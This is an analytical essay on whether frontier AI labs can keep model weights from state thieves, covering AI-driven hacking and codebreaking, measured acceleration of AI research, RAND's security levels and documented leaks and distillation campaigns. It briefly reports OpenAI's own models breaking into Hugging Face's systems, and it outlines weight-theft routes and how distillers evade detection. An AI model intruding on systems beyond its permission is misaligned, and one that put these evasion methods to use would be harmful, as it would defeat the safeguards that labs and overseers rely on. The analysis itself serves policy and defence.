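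The NSA's interest in Mythos may be the best evidence that the model provides an edge. The Financial Times reported in June that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations (cited in Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). Two people familiar with the arrangement thought it would help the agency get into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. The NSA is one of the world's strongest hacking services, and it apparently thought the model would add to what its own staff could do. A weaker service that stole the same model would probably gain more.

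The edge would shrink as defenders used similar models to fix their software. In June the Five Eyes partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged executives to do so quickly. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

### Weaknesses in encryption

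Mythos exploits mistakes in particular programs, which programmers can correct one at a time. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that experts believe nobody can solve in a reasonable time, and a weakness in an encryption method can affect every program that uses it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

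Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat then either.

How much this matters for state power depends on facts that neither the companies nor the government has released. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) points out that they have not named the affected standards or revealed whether the flaws break them or only weaken the mathematics behind them. An agency that could read a rival's encrypted messages would have one of the greatest advantages in intelligence, but a method that only shortened an attack from a trillion years to a billion would have no practical use.

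Two results that Anthropic did publish show how wide that range is. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes using Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to find a new attack on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected a system in use. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily check the first, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys from a weaker version of HAWK. The AES result is harder to confirm because it only speeds up an attack. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right theorem.

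The December findings support the claim about an edge more than the hacking tests do, because agencies like the NSA exist to read other countries' communications. They also count against a permanent lead. Two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third, perhaps in China, might too. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point when they wrote that American labs "are not the only research labs". Moving to the new standards is a remedy, and both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. Any advantage would fade as others did the same, though a spy who had recorded old messages might still be able to read them if the weakness proved to be a full break.

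The findings themselves are also something a state would want to steal. A state that stole a model's weights would still have to ask the right questions and run the model long enough to get an answer, whereas a stolen written description of a weakness would give it the answer immediately and might fit in an email. The two companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, though no law required it.

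### Progress in automating AI research

Hacking and codebreaking could give a country an advantage, but neither would obviously make that advantage grow, whereas AI that improves AI might. A lab whose models speed up its research gets better models sooner, and those speed up its research further. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help.

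Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its systems in May. But code takes little effort to produce, and more of it does not mean proportionally more progress. Three tests better show which parts of research a model can do.

- Running experiments toward a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
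- Designing experiments. Two researchers spent about a week on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. Humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, though, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.
- Choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked models what they would have done. Another model judged that Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. Since Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, the improvement means more than the score.

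Capability test results are strongest where answers are easy to check and weakest where judgment matters. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think this gap is growing. They tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Anthropic answers that most progress comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so a model with little research judgment could still greatly speed up the field.

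METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside estimate of the total effect in November, after Anthropic gave METR unusual access to the company. METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

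Few people can check this estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The public therefore can't examine much of the evidence about how much secrecy the labs need. Someone who distrusts the labs could reasonably give the estimate less weight, though METR was free to share its main conclusions.

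The company has a commercial reason to describe its progress as dramatic and a legal reason to be careful, since it made one such statement in a securities filing. In that filing, it warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace of progress, where AI could plausibly explain the doubling. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

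Measurement is becoming more important, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on public models, that it is also getting harder. If tests keep running out of difficult tasks, a government that waits for an agreed measurement may act only after models have passed the point it was trying to detect.

### Forecasts of automated research

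METR's estimate quickly changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which they define roughly as AI that a company would keep even if it had to fire all its human researchers instead, and even if it could have the best humans in the world. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, had put the odds at 50% that it would happen before 2029. On November 10, all of them forecast that it would probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

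They start with METR's numbers. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8). That puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario about rapidly automated research.

The forecast has some obvious weaknesses. It represents about half a dozen colleagues who share a model and a way of thinking, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the median of a large and varied survey. They published in a hurry and acknowledged that the modeling might contain errors. The most bullish forecaster's estimate shifted by more than a year in three months, which suggests that the next surprise could move the group just as far in either direction. But no survey from before November, however large, could reflect METR's estimate.

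*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes the date when AI can do all the research from the date when one country becomes dominant. Davidson became much more inclined to expect full automation soon, but only moderately more inclined to expect progress to accelerate afterward until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year relies on the pace of progress compounding. Suppose, for example, that a lab already moves at twice its old pace, and that its pace doubles again with each further year's worth of progress at the old rate. The first year's worth then takes six months, the next takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks. The total never exceeds twelve months, however much progress is added. If the pace instead stays at double, the lab makes two years'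 worth of progress in twelve months, which is a lot, but rivals could still catch up.

Davidson breaks the loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the first step has proved much stronger than he expected. The second is less certain, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A doubling without an obvious chip shortage rules out the view that chips would hold progress back from the start, but he thinks they still could later. All three steps must stay strong for a long time to give a country a permanent lead, but a country can gain an edge by being some months ahead when it matters.

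### Whether better models quickly become power

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that automated research would lead to a decisive military advantage. The 2026 measurements make his premise about automated research more plausible than it seemed then.

Kapoor and colleagues accept much of that premise. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think how fast it transforms society will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years, so a country with a brilliant model would not become healthier right away. Two of the three had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

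The same reasoning applies to much of military power. A model can design a better drone in an afternoon, but a country still has to build factories, train crews and convince officers to change how they fight. A rival that is a year behind in models might be only slightly behind on the battlefield. This delay would favor partnership or laissez-faire, because governments would have time to notice a military advantage developing.

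The reply applies much less to hacking and codebreaking. An intelligence agency already has the staff, targets and legal authority, and it can start using a new model without changes in the rest of society. The NSA was reportedly adapting Mythos within two months of its announcement. So the reply is stronger against the claim that AI will soon transform whole economies and armies than against the claim that it will soon give some spies an edge over others. Someone who wants strict security mainly because of espionage does not need to show that AI will soon transform the economy.

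### When a law would come too late

Timing affects what kind of policy makes sense as well as how urgent it is. Suppose top-level defenses take five years to build, roughly what security reviewers have estimated for SL5. If a decisive model arrives in two years, labs that start today will be three years late. If it arrives in ten, they could wait five years and learn more before starting. Now suppose that labs will not start without a law, and that Congress needs two years to pass one and bring it into force.

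| Decisive model arrives in | Labs start today | Labs start after a law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 years late | 5 years late |
| 6 years | 1 year to spare | 1 year late |
| 10 years | 5 years to spare | 3 years to spare |

The pressure to pass a mandate at once is therefore greatest when timelines are neither very short nor very long. If a strategically decisive model arrives in two years, the law takes effect just as the model arrives, before labs have built any of the required security. If the model is ten years away, Congress has time to study the problem. In between, a prompt law would come close to taking effect in time, and each year of delay adds a year of exposure.

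People who believe the shortest forecasts should care most about measures that take only weeks. A lab can cut the number of employees who can copy weights, accept a briefing on the groups probing its network, or let government hackers test its defenses. The executive order of June 2026 was similarly quick, and a statute would have taken much longer, but the order deals mainly with the cyber abilities of models and the defense of government networks. It gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of those abilities and to design a scheme in which developers could offer the government up to 30 days of early access, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

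This argument has two limits. A law that comes too late to protect the first decisive model can still protect its successors, so it has some value unless the first theft decides the outcome, which again requires the lead to be permanent. The government can also sometimes compel labs without a new law. The Cairo Review describes how the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5, in 2026. Someone who expects decisive models very soon could therefore still favor orders over offers of help, without waiting for legislation, if existing powers allow such orders.

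### How long stolen weights stay useful

Stolen model weights go out of date. If the length of cyber tasks that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the newest models a year after a theft can handle tasks almost six times as long as the stolen one can. Even if the doubling takes eight months, they can handle tasks almost three times as long. A state could also wait for someone to publish a comparable model instead of stealing one, since open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by only 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests.

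How much the aging of stolen weights matters depends on what the thief wants. A terrorist only needs a model that is good enough, so old weights stay dangerous as long as their targets stay vulnerable. A state that wants an edge over a rival loses most of it once the rival has a better model, but its spy agency may do lasting damage before then. If the agency used the model to get into a power company's network for one night, it could leave behind a backdoor that works for years.

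The thief gains more if the model can speed up his own research, because he keeps that progress after the weights become obsolete. In a hypothetical example, a stolen model doubles a foreign lab's research pace for twelve months, until the lab has equally good models of its own. The lab ends the year twelve months further along than it would have been without the theft. If a chip shortage limited the speedup to 20%, the lab would gain only 2.4 months. The doubling that METR measured happened at a company with abundant computing power, and a thief with much less might sooner run into the limits that Davidson describes.

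A spy who stays inside a lab can copy each new model as the lab finishes it, so it hardly matters how quickly any one model becomes outdated. Faster progress therefore makes a single break-in less valuable and lasting access more valuable, which gives labs a reason to spend more on detecting and removing intruders.

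## How well labs could withstand state attackers: threat models and security reviews

Whether a lab can keep a foreign intelligence service out depends partly on how badly that service wants to get in. Security teams plan their defenses with a threat model. They list the ways someone could reach what they are protecting, judge which attackers could use each one, and choose defenses to match. A jeweler who expects shoplifters buys locked display cases, while one who expects an armed gang also buys a vault. Building a threat model also forces a team to state which attackers it has decided not to prepare for.

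### RAND's map of the routes to the weights

RAND's 2024 study, which introduced the five security levels, is the founding threat model for AI labs. RAND interviewed 32 people, 18 of whom worked or had worked at frontier labs. The others came from government, the security industry and the study of insider threats. The researchers found 38 routes to a model's weights. They included a route if it had worked in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented expected it to become practical, or if several of them vouched that it had been used in attacks that remain secret.

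| Kind of route | Number | Did experts agree on who could use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Mostly |
| Stealing or abusing logins | 4 | Mostly |
| Breaking the system that controls access | 4 | Mostly |
| Going around the main security system | 3 | Mostly |
| Attacks particular to AI, including distillation | 5 | They agreed that it was very uncertain |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | 3 | No |
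| Getting physical access | 7 | No |
| Going through suppliers | 3 | No |
| Recruiting, pressuring or planting people | 5 | No |

The experts then rated how each class of attacker would fare on each route against a hypothetical ordinary technology company with SL1 defenses, from 1 (a single operation would probably fail) to 5 (it would probably succeed). RAND used the ratings to assign each defense to roughly the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. Only eight routes scored 1 for every attacker below SL4 and higher for states. Criminals and insiders can use most of the others, so states differ mainly because they succeed more often and can keep trying.

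Repeated attempts greatly improve an attacker's odds. If one operation has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance that at least one works. Layers of defense lower the odds. An attacker who gets past each layer one time in five gets past two layers 4% of the time and past four layers, the number RAND wants at SL4, only 0.16% of the time. Both calculations assume independence, which real attacks often lack. A lab that notices a failed attempt can fix the weakness, and a bribed engineer may get past several layers at once.

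AI may weaken layered defense further. Lohn (2026), who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, argued before a congressional commission on China in April that layering breaks down against an AI attacker that probes continually and learns where the holes are. In that testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, he added that the danger was still more hypothetical than realized. RAND's ratings describe what attackers could do in 2024, two years before Mythos.

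The ratings are also expert judgments, and the experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers, so the ratings are least reliable on the point that matters most to the policy argument. The method probably leans toward caution too. RAND threw out ratings that known facts contradicted, such as a claim that nobody could do something that someone had already done, and evidence can prove that an attack is feasible but not that it is impossible. RAND defends its caution by arguing that states probably have methods that security experts have never seen. But because RAND chose a weakly defended victim, the scores overstate the danger to a lab that has improved its security.

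Some people involved in the study had interests of their own. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-authored the study, according to the company's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and an AI security company may gain when labs worry about theft. The 14 interviewees then employed by frontier labs may have had the opposite incentive, since a harsh scale would make their employers look careless.

### Why a state might win

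A leading intelligence service can put more people and time into a break-in than a lab can easily match. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes cyber-espionage organizations with more than 1,000 staff that run operations for years. While hackers work on the network, recruiters approach employees and a logistics team looks for ways to tamper with equipment before it reaches the lab, and the lab has to stop all of them. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

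States also collect software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Security teams sometimes estimate their safety by what it would cost to buy or develop a tool that exploits such a flaw, perhaps $500,000 for a popular browser. RAND warns that this is misleading, because a state that already has the tool can reuse it for very little. Lohn points out that AI labs have become more attractive targets because their models have found thousands of flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and a thief who stole the list could use it against everyone else.

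States also have an advantage in recruiting insiders. Lohn describes how the Chinese government has tempted researchers with its Thousand Talents program and coerced others through Operation Fox Hunt. AI Frontiers cites a count, based on undergraduate degrees, in which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers came from China. Where someone was born is no evidence of disloyalty, but a company can do little for an employee whose relatives live within reach of such a government. Finally, a state's hackers usually have legal protection at home, so they can keep trying after a failed attack that may have sent a criminal to prison.

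Large budgets have not been enough to keep such attackers out of other organizations. RAND's examples of serious breaches include Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies. The breaches of intelligence agencies also weaken the case for mandates a little, because the people who might write the rules and check compliance have failed to protect their own secrets.

However, a state will use its best people and tools to steal the weights only if it wants them enough. Lohn thinks China's motives are mixed. He says American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, while China is trying to spread cheap models that are good enough for many uses. Beijing also blocks American AI services and fears that foreign models carry hidden triggers. But Lohn thinks the incentive to steal is growing as models become useful for hacking. He notes that Mythos was not on sale, so a government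 that wanted to know what the model could do had to steal it.

How much security a lab needs depends on how highly a state prioritizes attacking it. Security level 4 (SL4) is meant to stop a leading intelligence service's routine operations, and SL5 its top-priority ones. If a lab is one target among hundreds, SL4 may be enough. But someone who expects the next model to be strategically decisive should also expect China to make the lab a top priority, in which case it would need SL5.

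### Why a lab might hold out

Labs have some advantages that most victims of espionage lack. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, told AI Frontiers that most work in a lab doesn't require direct access to the full weights of the best model. The lab can keep a few copies on dedicated machines and let people who don't need the weights use the model through software that doesn't expose them.

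The size of the weights also helps protect them if the lab limits how fast data can leave. AI Frontiers acknowledges that someone with unrestricted access could copy terabytes without much trouble, but SL4 calls for hardware that enforces such a limit. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out one gigabyte a day, copying them would take 2,000 days, or more than five years, by which time they would be obsolete. A lab can install this hardware itself if it runs its own data centers, but needs the owner's cooperation if it rents them.

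Many of the weaknesses that attackers use are also easy to fix. Lohn says that most major past intrusions came from lapses such as default passwords and unencrypted data, and he hopes AI will help defenders find them. Frontier labs have the best AI models and can afford excellent engineers, so they are well placed to do this first. A supporter of laissez-faire can reasonably expect a company with that much to lose to fix such lapses without being told to.

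Selling access to a model undoes part of this advantage. In 2024 SecurityWeek quoted RAND's judgment that protecting models connected to the internet from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". Nevo gave a reason the following year. After decades of trial and error, cryptographers know that a system can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it, but nobody has comparable assurance about AI models. Researchers have already recovered parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A lab could avoid this risk by keeping its strongest model offline, but then it couldn't sell access to that model, and its own researchers would find the model harder to use.

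### The reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

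Anthropic disputed the characterization of the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. The reviews are not public, so outsiders can't tell which SL3 measures the labs lack or how serious the gaps are. There is good reason to keep such details secret, since they would help a thief, but the public then has to take the ratings on trust.

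Anthropic's objection could mean that outside reviews are too harsh or too lenient, since reviewers who cannot see inside a company may miss weaknesses as well as defenses that work. Even with full access, reviewers would have to use judgment. RAND calls it "challenging and even controversial" to decide which real systems meet its requirements, and it describes its benchmarks as a guide for security teams rather than a compliance standard. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a lab that lacks a few SL3 measures has reached SL3.

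They would be much less likely to disagree about SL4. In a risk report in August, Anthropic had already said that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop them, and that it was investing heavily in being able to. A company gains little by admitting this about itself, so the admission is better evidence than the anonymous ratings, though this reasoning applies less to its claim about competitors. The dispute is over whether the two labs can reliably stop criminals and ordinary insiders.

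In September, three researchers from a small Indian firm called Hacktron broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Breaking into a company is far short of stealing its model weights, but a state could use many more people. In an earlier talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team argued that labs were not yet ready for state attackers, but that the problem could be solved with work.

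### What a lab can buy and what only a government has

The partnership and laissez-faire positions differ most clearly over defenses that no company can buy. If a rich lab could buy everything it needed, government help would at most save it money. The table groups the main defenses by who can supply them.

| Defense | What a lab can do alone | What government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting copies and access | Nearly everything | Little |
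| Repairing and monitoring software | Most of it | Warnings about flaws that foreign spies are using |
| Test break-ins | Hire an elite private team | Testers with classified knowledge of foreign methods |
| Checking staff | Call references, watch for unusual behavior at work | Checks against intelligence files |
| Securing suppliers | Choose suppliers carefully, inspect parts | Intelligence on suppliers that a foreign service has penetrated |
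| Isolated buildings and special hardware | Build them, at high cost | Experience with classified sites, and money |
| Deterring the attacker | Almost nothing | Arrests, sanctions and retaliation |

Almost all the measures that RAND lists for SL1 to SL3 fall in the middle column. They include restricted access to weights, frequent software updates, guarded data centers and a program to detect disloyal insiders. In its later work on training methods, RAND likewise found that the measures at the lower levels were close to industry best practice and that most frontier developers might already have them. The government's help becomes harder to replace at SL4 and SL5, where the attacker may use a flaw that only another intelligence service has noticed.

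The December ratings are therefore evidence of the labs' will as well as their ability. Lack of government help is a good explanation for a lab's failure to reach SL4 or SL5 but a poor one for its failure to reach SL3, because the lab could have bought nearly everything SL3 requires on the open market. The labs may be growing too fast for their security teams to keep up, or the measures may slow research more than executives will accept. A supporter of laissez-faire could answer that the executives weighed the risks and chose sensibly. That answer is weaker if much of the loss from a theft would fall on other people, as Nevo has argued.

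The former officials quoted in the December reporting emphasized different remedies. Rosen wanted a form of partnership in which the government would give labs classified threat assessments and specialized expertise (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had also led intelligence operations at the NSA, thought the labs had plenty of room to improve their defenses and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She saw a mismatch between what labs say about the dangers and what they spend on security. A requirement would address that mismatch, but it would not by itself give labs the intelligence they lack.

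Lohn's testimony combines the two. He wants the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to exchange threat information with labs. He also wants mandatory security standards for companies large enough to afford them, with more specific requirements than the state laws in California and New York. If Congress won't pass a law, he suggests that CISA might be able to issue directives to AI companies, as another agency has done for pipelines and railways. He also proposes making labs show that they can protect their technology before they receive public support, such as help with energy or financing, though a lab that doesn't need the support could still refuse.

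Partnership only works if government agencies can give labs useful help. Lohn described CISA as short of staff after layoffs, with uncertain leadership and interruptions from government shutdowns, and he asked Congress to stabilize it. An agency in that condition would struggle to advise labs, and even more to inspect them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that labs use internally, proposes a minimum standard high enough to stop SL4 attackers, supported by government expertise and money, so its plan also depends on officials being able to provide both.

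### How long SL4 and SL5 would take, and what they would cost

The public estimates are rough, and the five years for SL5 is a planning assumption. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that some of the measures needed to protect training methods from the most capable states might require government support and "years of preparation". They were writing about methods rather than weights, though the two share many defenses. Certain steps are hard to speed up with money. As AI Frontiers pointed out in 2025, a standard government background check can take months or even years, and a lab with hundreds of people in sensitive jobs would need many of them. The lab would also have to design special hardware, have it made and test it.

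Cost estimates are even vaguer. Rosen said better security would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving employees less access, and she warned that this would slow development. The slowdown may well cost more than guards and equipment. In an example with invented numbers, a lab spends $10 billion a year on research, and reaching SL4 costs $500 million a year. If the new restrictions also make researchers 10% less productive, the lab loses another $1 billion worth of research. A government grant could pay for the equipment but could not make up the lost time, which matters to a lab whose rivals have not slowed down.

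The size of the slowdown would depend on how many people the restrictions cover. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would sooner join a startup than live in rural North Dakota. Nevo responded to such concerns by saying that SL5 would not put a whole company inside a sealed building, and that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on frontier models. His answer is persuasive for weights, which a lab can keep in a few places, but less so for training methods, which are harder to confine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that protecting methods from the strongest states could mean restricting remote work, travel and communication. A lab that wanted SL4 protection for both weights and methods should therefore expect most of the disruption to come from protecting the methods.

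## What has been taken from AI labs: thefts, leaks and copying campaigns

If the December ratings are right, a leading intelligence service could probably break into OpenAI or Anthropic. By early December 2026, however, no lab or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. The weights of Meta's LLaMA did leak in March 2023, when someone posted them online about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers, but nobody has shown that a state was involved.

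Most of the known incidents at American labs involved something other than weights.

| Incident | What got out | Who took it | Did anyone show that a state was behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Over 2,000 pages about chips and data centers | An employee, Linwei Ding | No; a judge found the evidence insufficient |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Private information about its technology | An unnamed hacker | No |
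| Several labs, since late 2024 | Answers from their models, for training rival models | Six companies in China, according to US agencies | No, though the agencies think Beijing probably knew |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Details of Mythos and the source code of Claude Code | Nobody; Anthropic exposed both by mistake | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview | Members of a private online group | No |

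The table leaves out break-ins by friendly researchers and by OpenAI's own models, which got into Hugging Face's systems in July.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From about May 2022 to April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a network card that lets them exchange data quickly. They covered the hardware and software for training models, not the models themselves. Meanwhile, Ding founded a company in China and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded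 the files to his own computer.

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him of all fourteen in January 2026, and the FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence of either. He saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he thought the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government".

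Chhabria had ruled earlier that the espionage law did not require prosecutors to show that China had ordered the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors also had a cooperative victim, an FBI investigation and Ding's application to a Shanghai talent program, in which he offered to help China catch up in computing power. They still could not convince the judge of the link. People who try to attribute a suspected theft from press reports have far less evidence.

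The case also tests the laissez-faire view that existing law can deter thieves. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities tied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing startup investor. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who carry out or benefit from significant trade secret theft, so officials could act without proving espionage. These penalties are some deterrent to investors who want American money, but they would matter much less to an intelligence officer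 in Beijing, whom American police cannot arrest.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google detected and reported the theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But the engineer still had the files 19 months after he began copying them, and a trained insider with a patient employer could presumably do better.

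### A hacked message system and a guessed address

*Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. The public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024, from the New York Times. According to the newspaper, OpenAI's executives told staff in April 2023 but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the agencies that track foreign hackers had no chance to check, and nobody outside the company would have known about the intrusion if employees had kept quiet.

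The Mythos incident became public sooner, though apparently not through Anthropic. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a startup that works on AI training.

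The group used the model but did not copy its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get access, China already had it. The incident does show that a state could probably have got in the same way, since spies routinely bribe contractors, but not that one did. Lindner also said that thousands of people probably had legitimate access through the roughly 40 companies to which Anthropic had given it, which makes a leak of access likely however well the weights are secured.

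### The distillation campaigns

American labs have published far more about distillation than about break-ins. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, Fox News reported. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match, so a lab that examined accounts one at a time might not notice anything unusual.

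The White House took up the complaint in a memo that April, and the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The NSA, CISA and FBI published the fullest official account in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, across millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. One of the most serious allegations is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

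The advisory explains how a company avoids being caught:

- It buys premium subscriptions in bulk and shares them among its developers.
- It sends requests through cloud providers, services that resell many models and hide who is asking, and gray-market proxies known as "transfer stations".
- If a lab blocks one path, software switches the requests to another.
- It checks the quality of the answers, in case the lab has started to degrade them on purpose.

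The last of these could undermine one of the agencies' own recommendations, that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The agencies also want labs to watch for signs of distillation, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and to share what they find with each other and with cloud companies.

The agencies wrote only one thing about Beijing's role, that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government ordered or paid for the practice. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by political leaders.

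The agencies' evidence is hard to check because their section on attribution lists companies, models and skills but not the account records behind them. Some details are also inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 first came out in January 2025, before most of those models existed. DeepSeek later released updated versions under the same names, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until late September 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download and run. These errors do not refute the main accusation, which matches separate reports from several labs, but they make the advisory a poor guide to how much any particular Chinese model owes to distillation.

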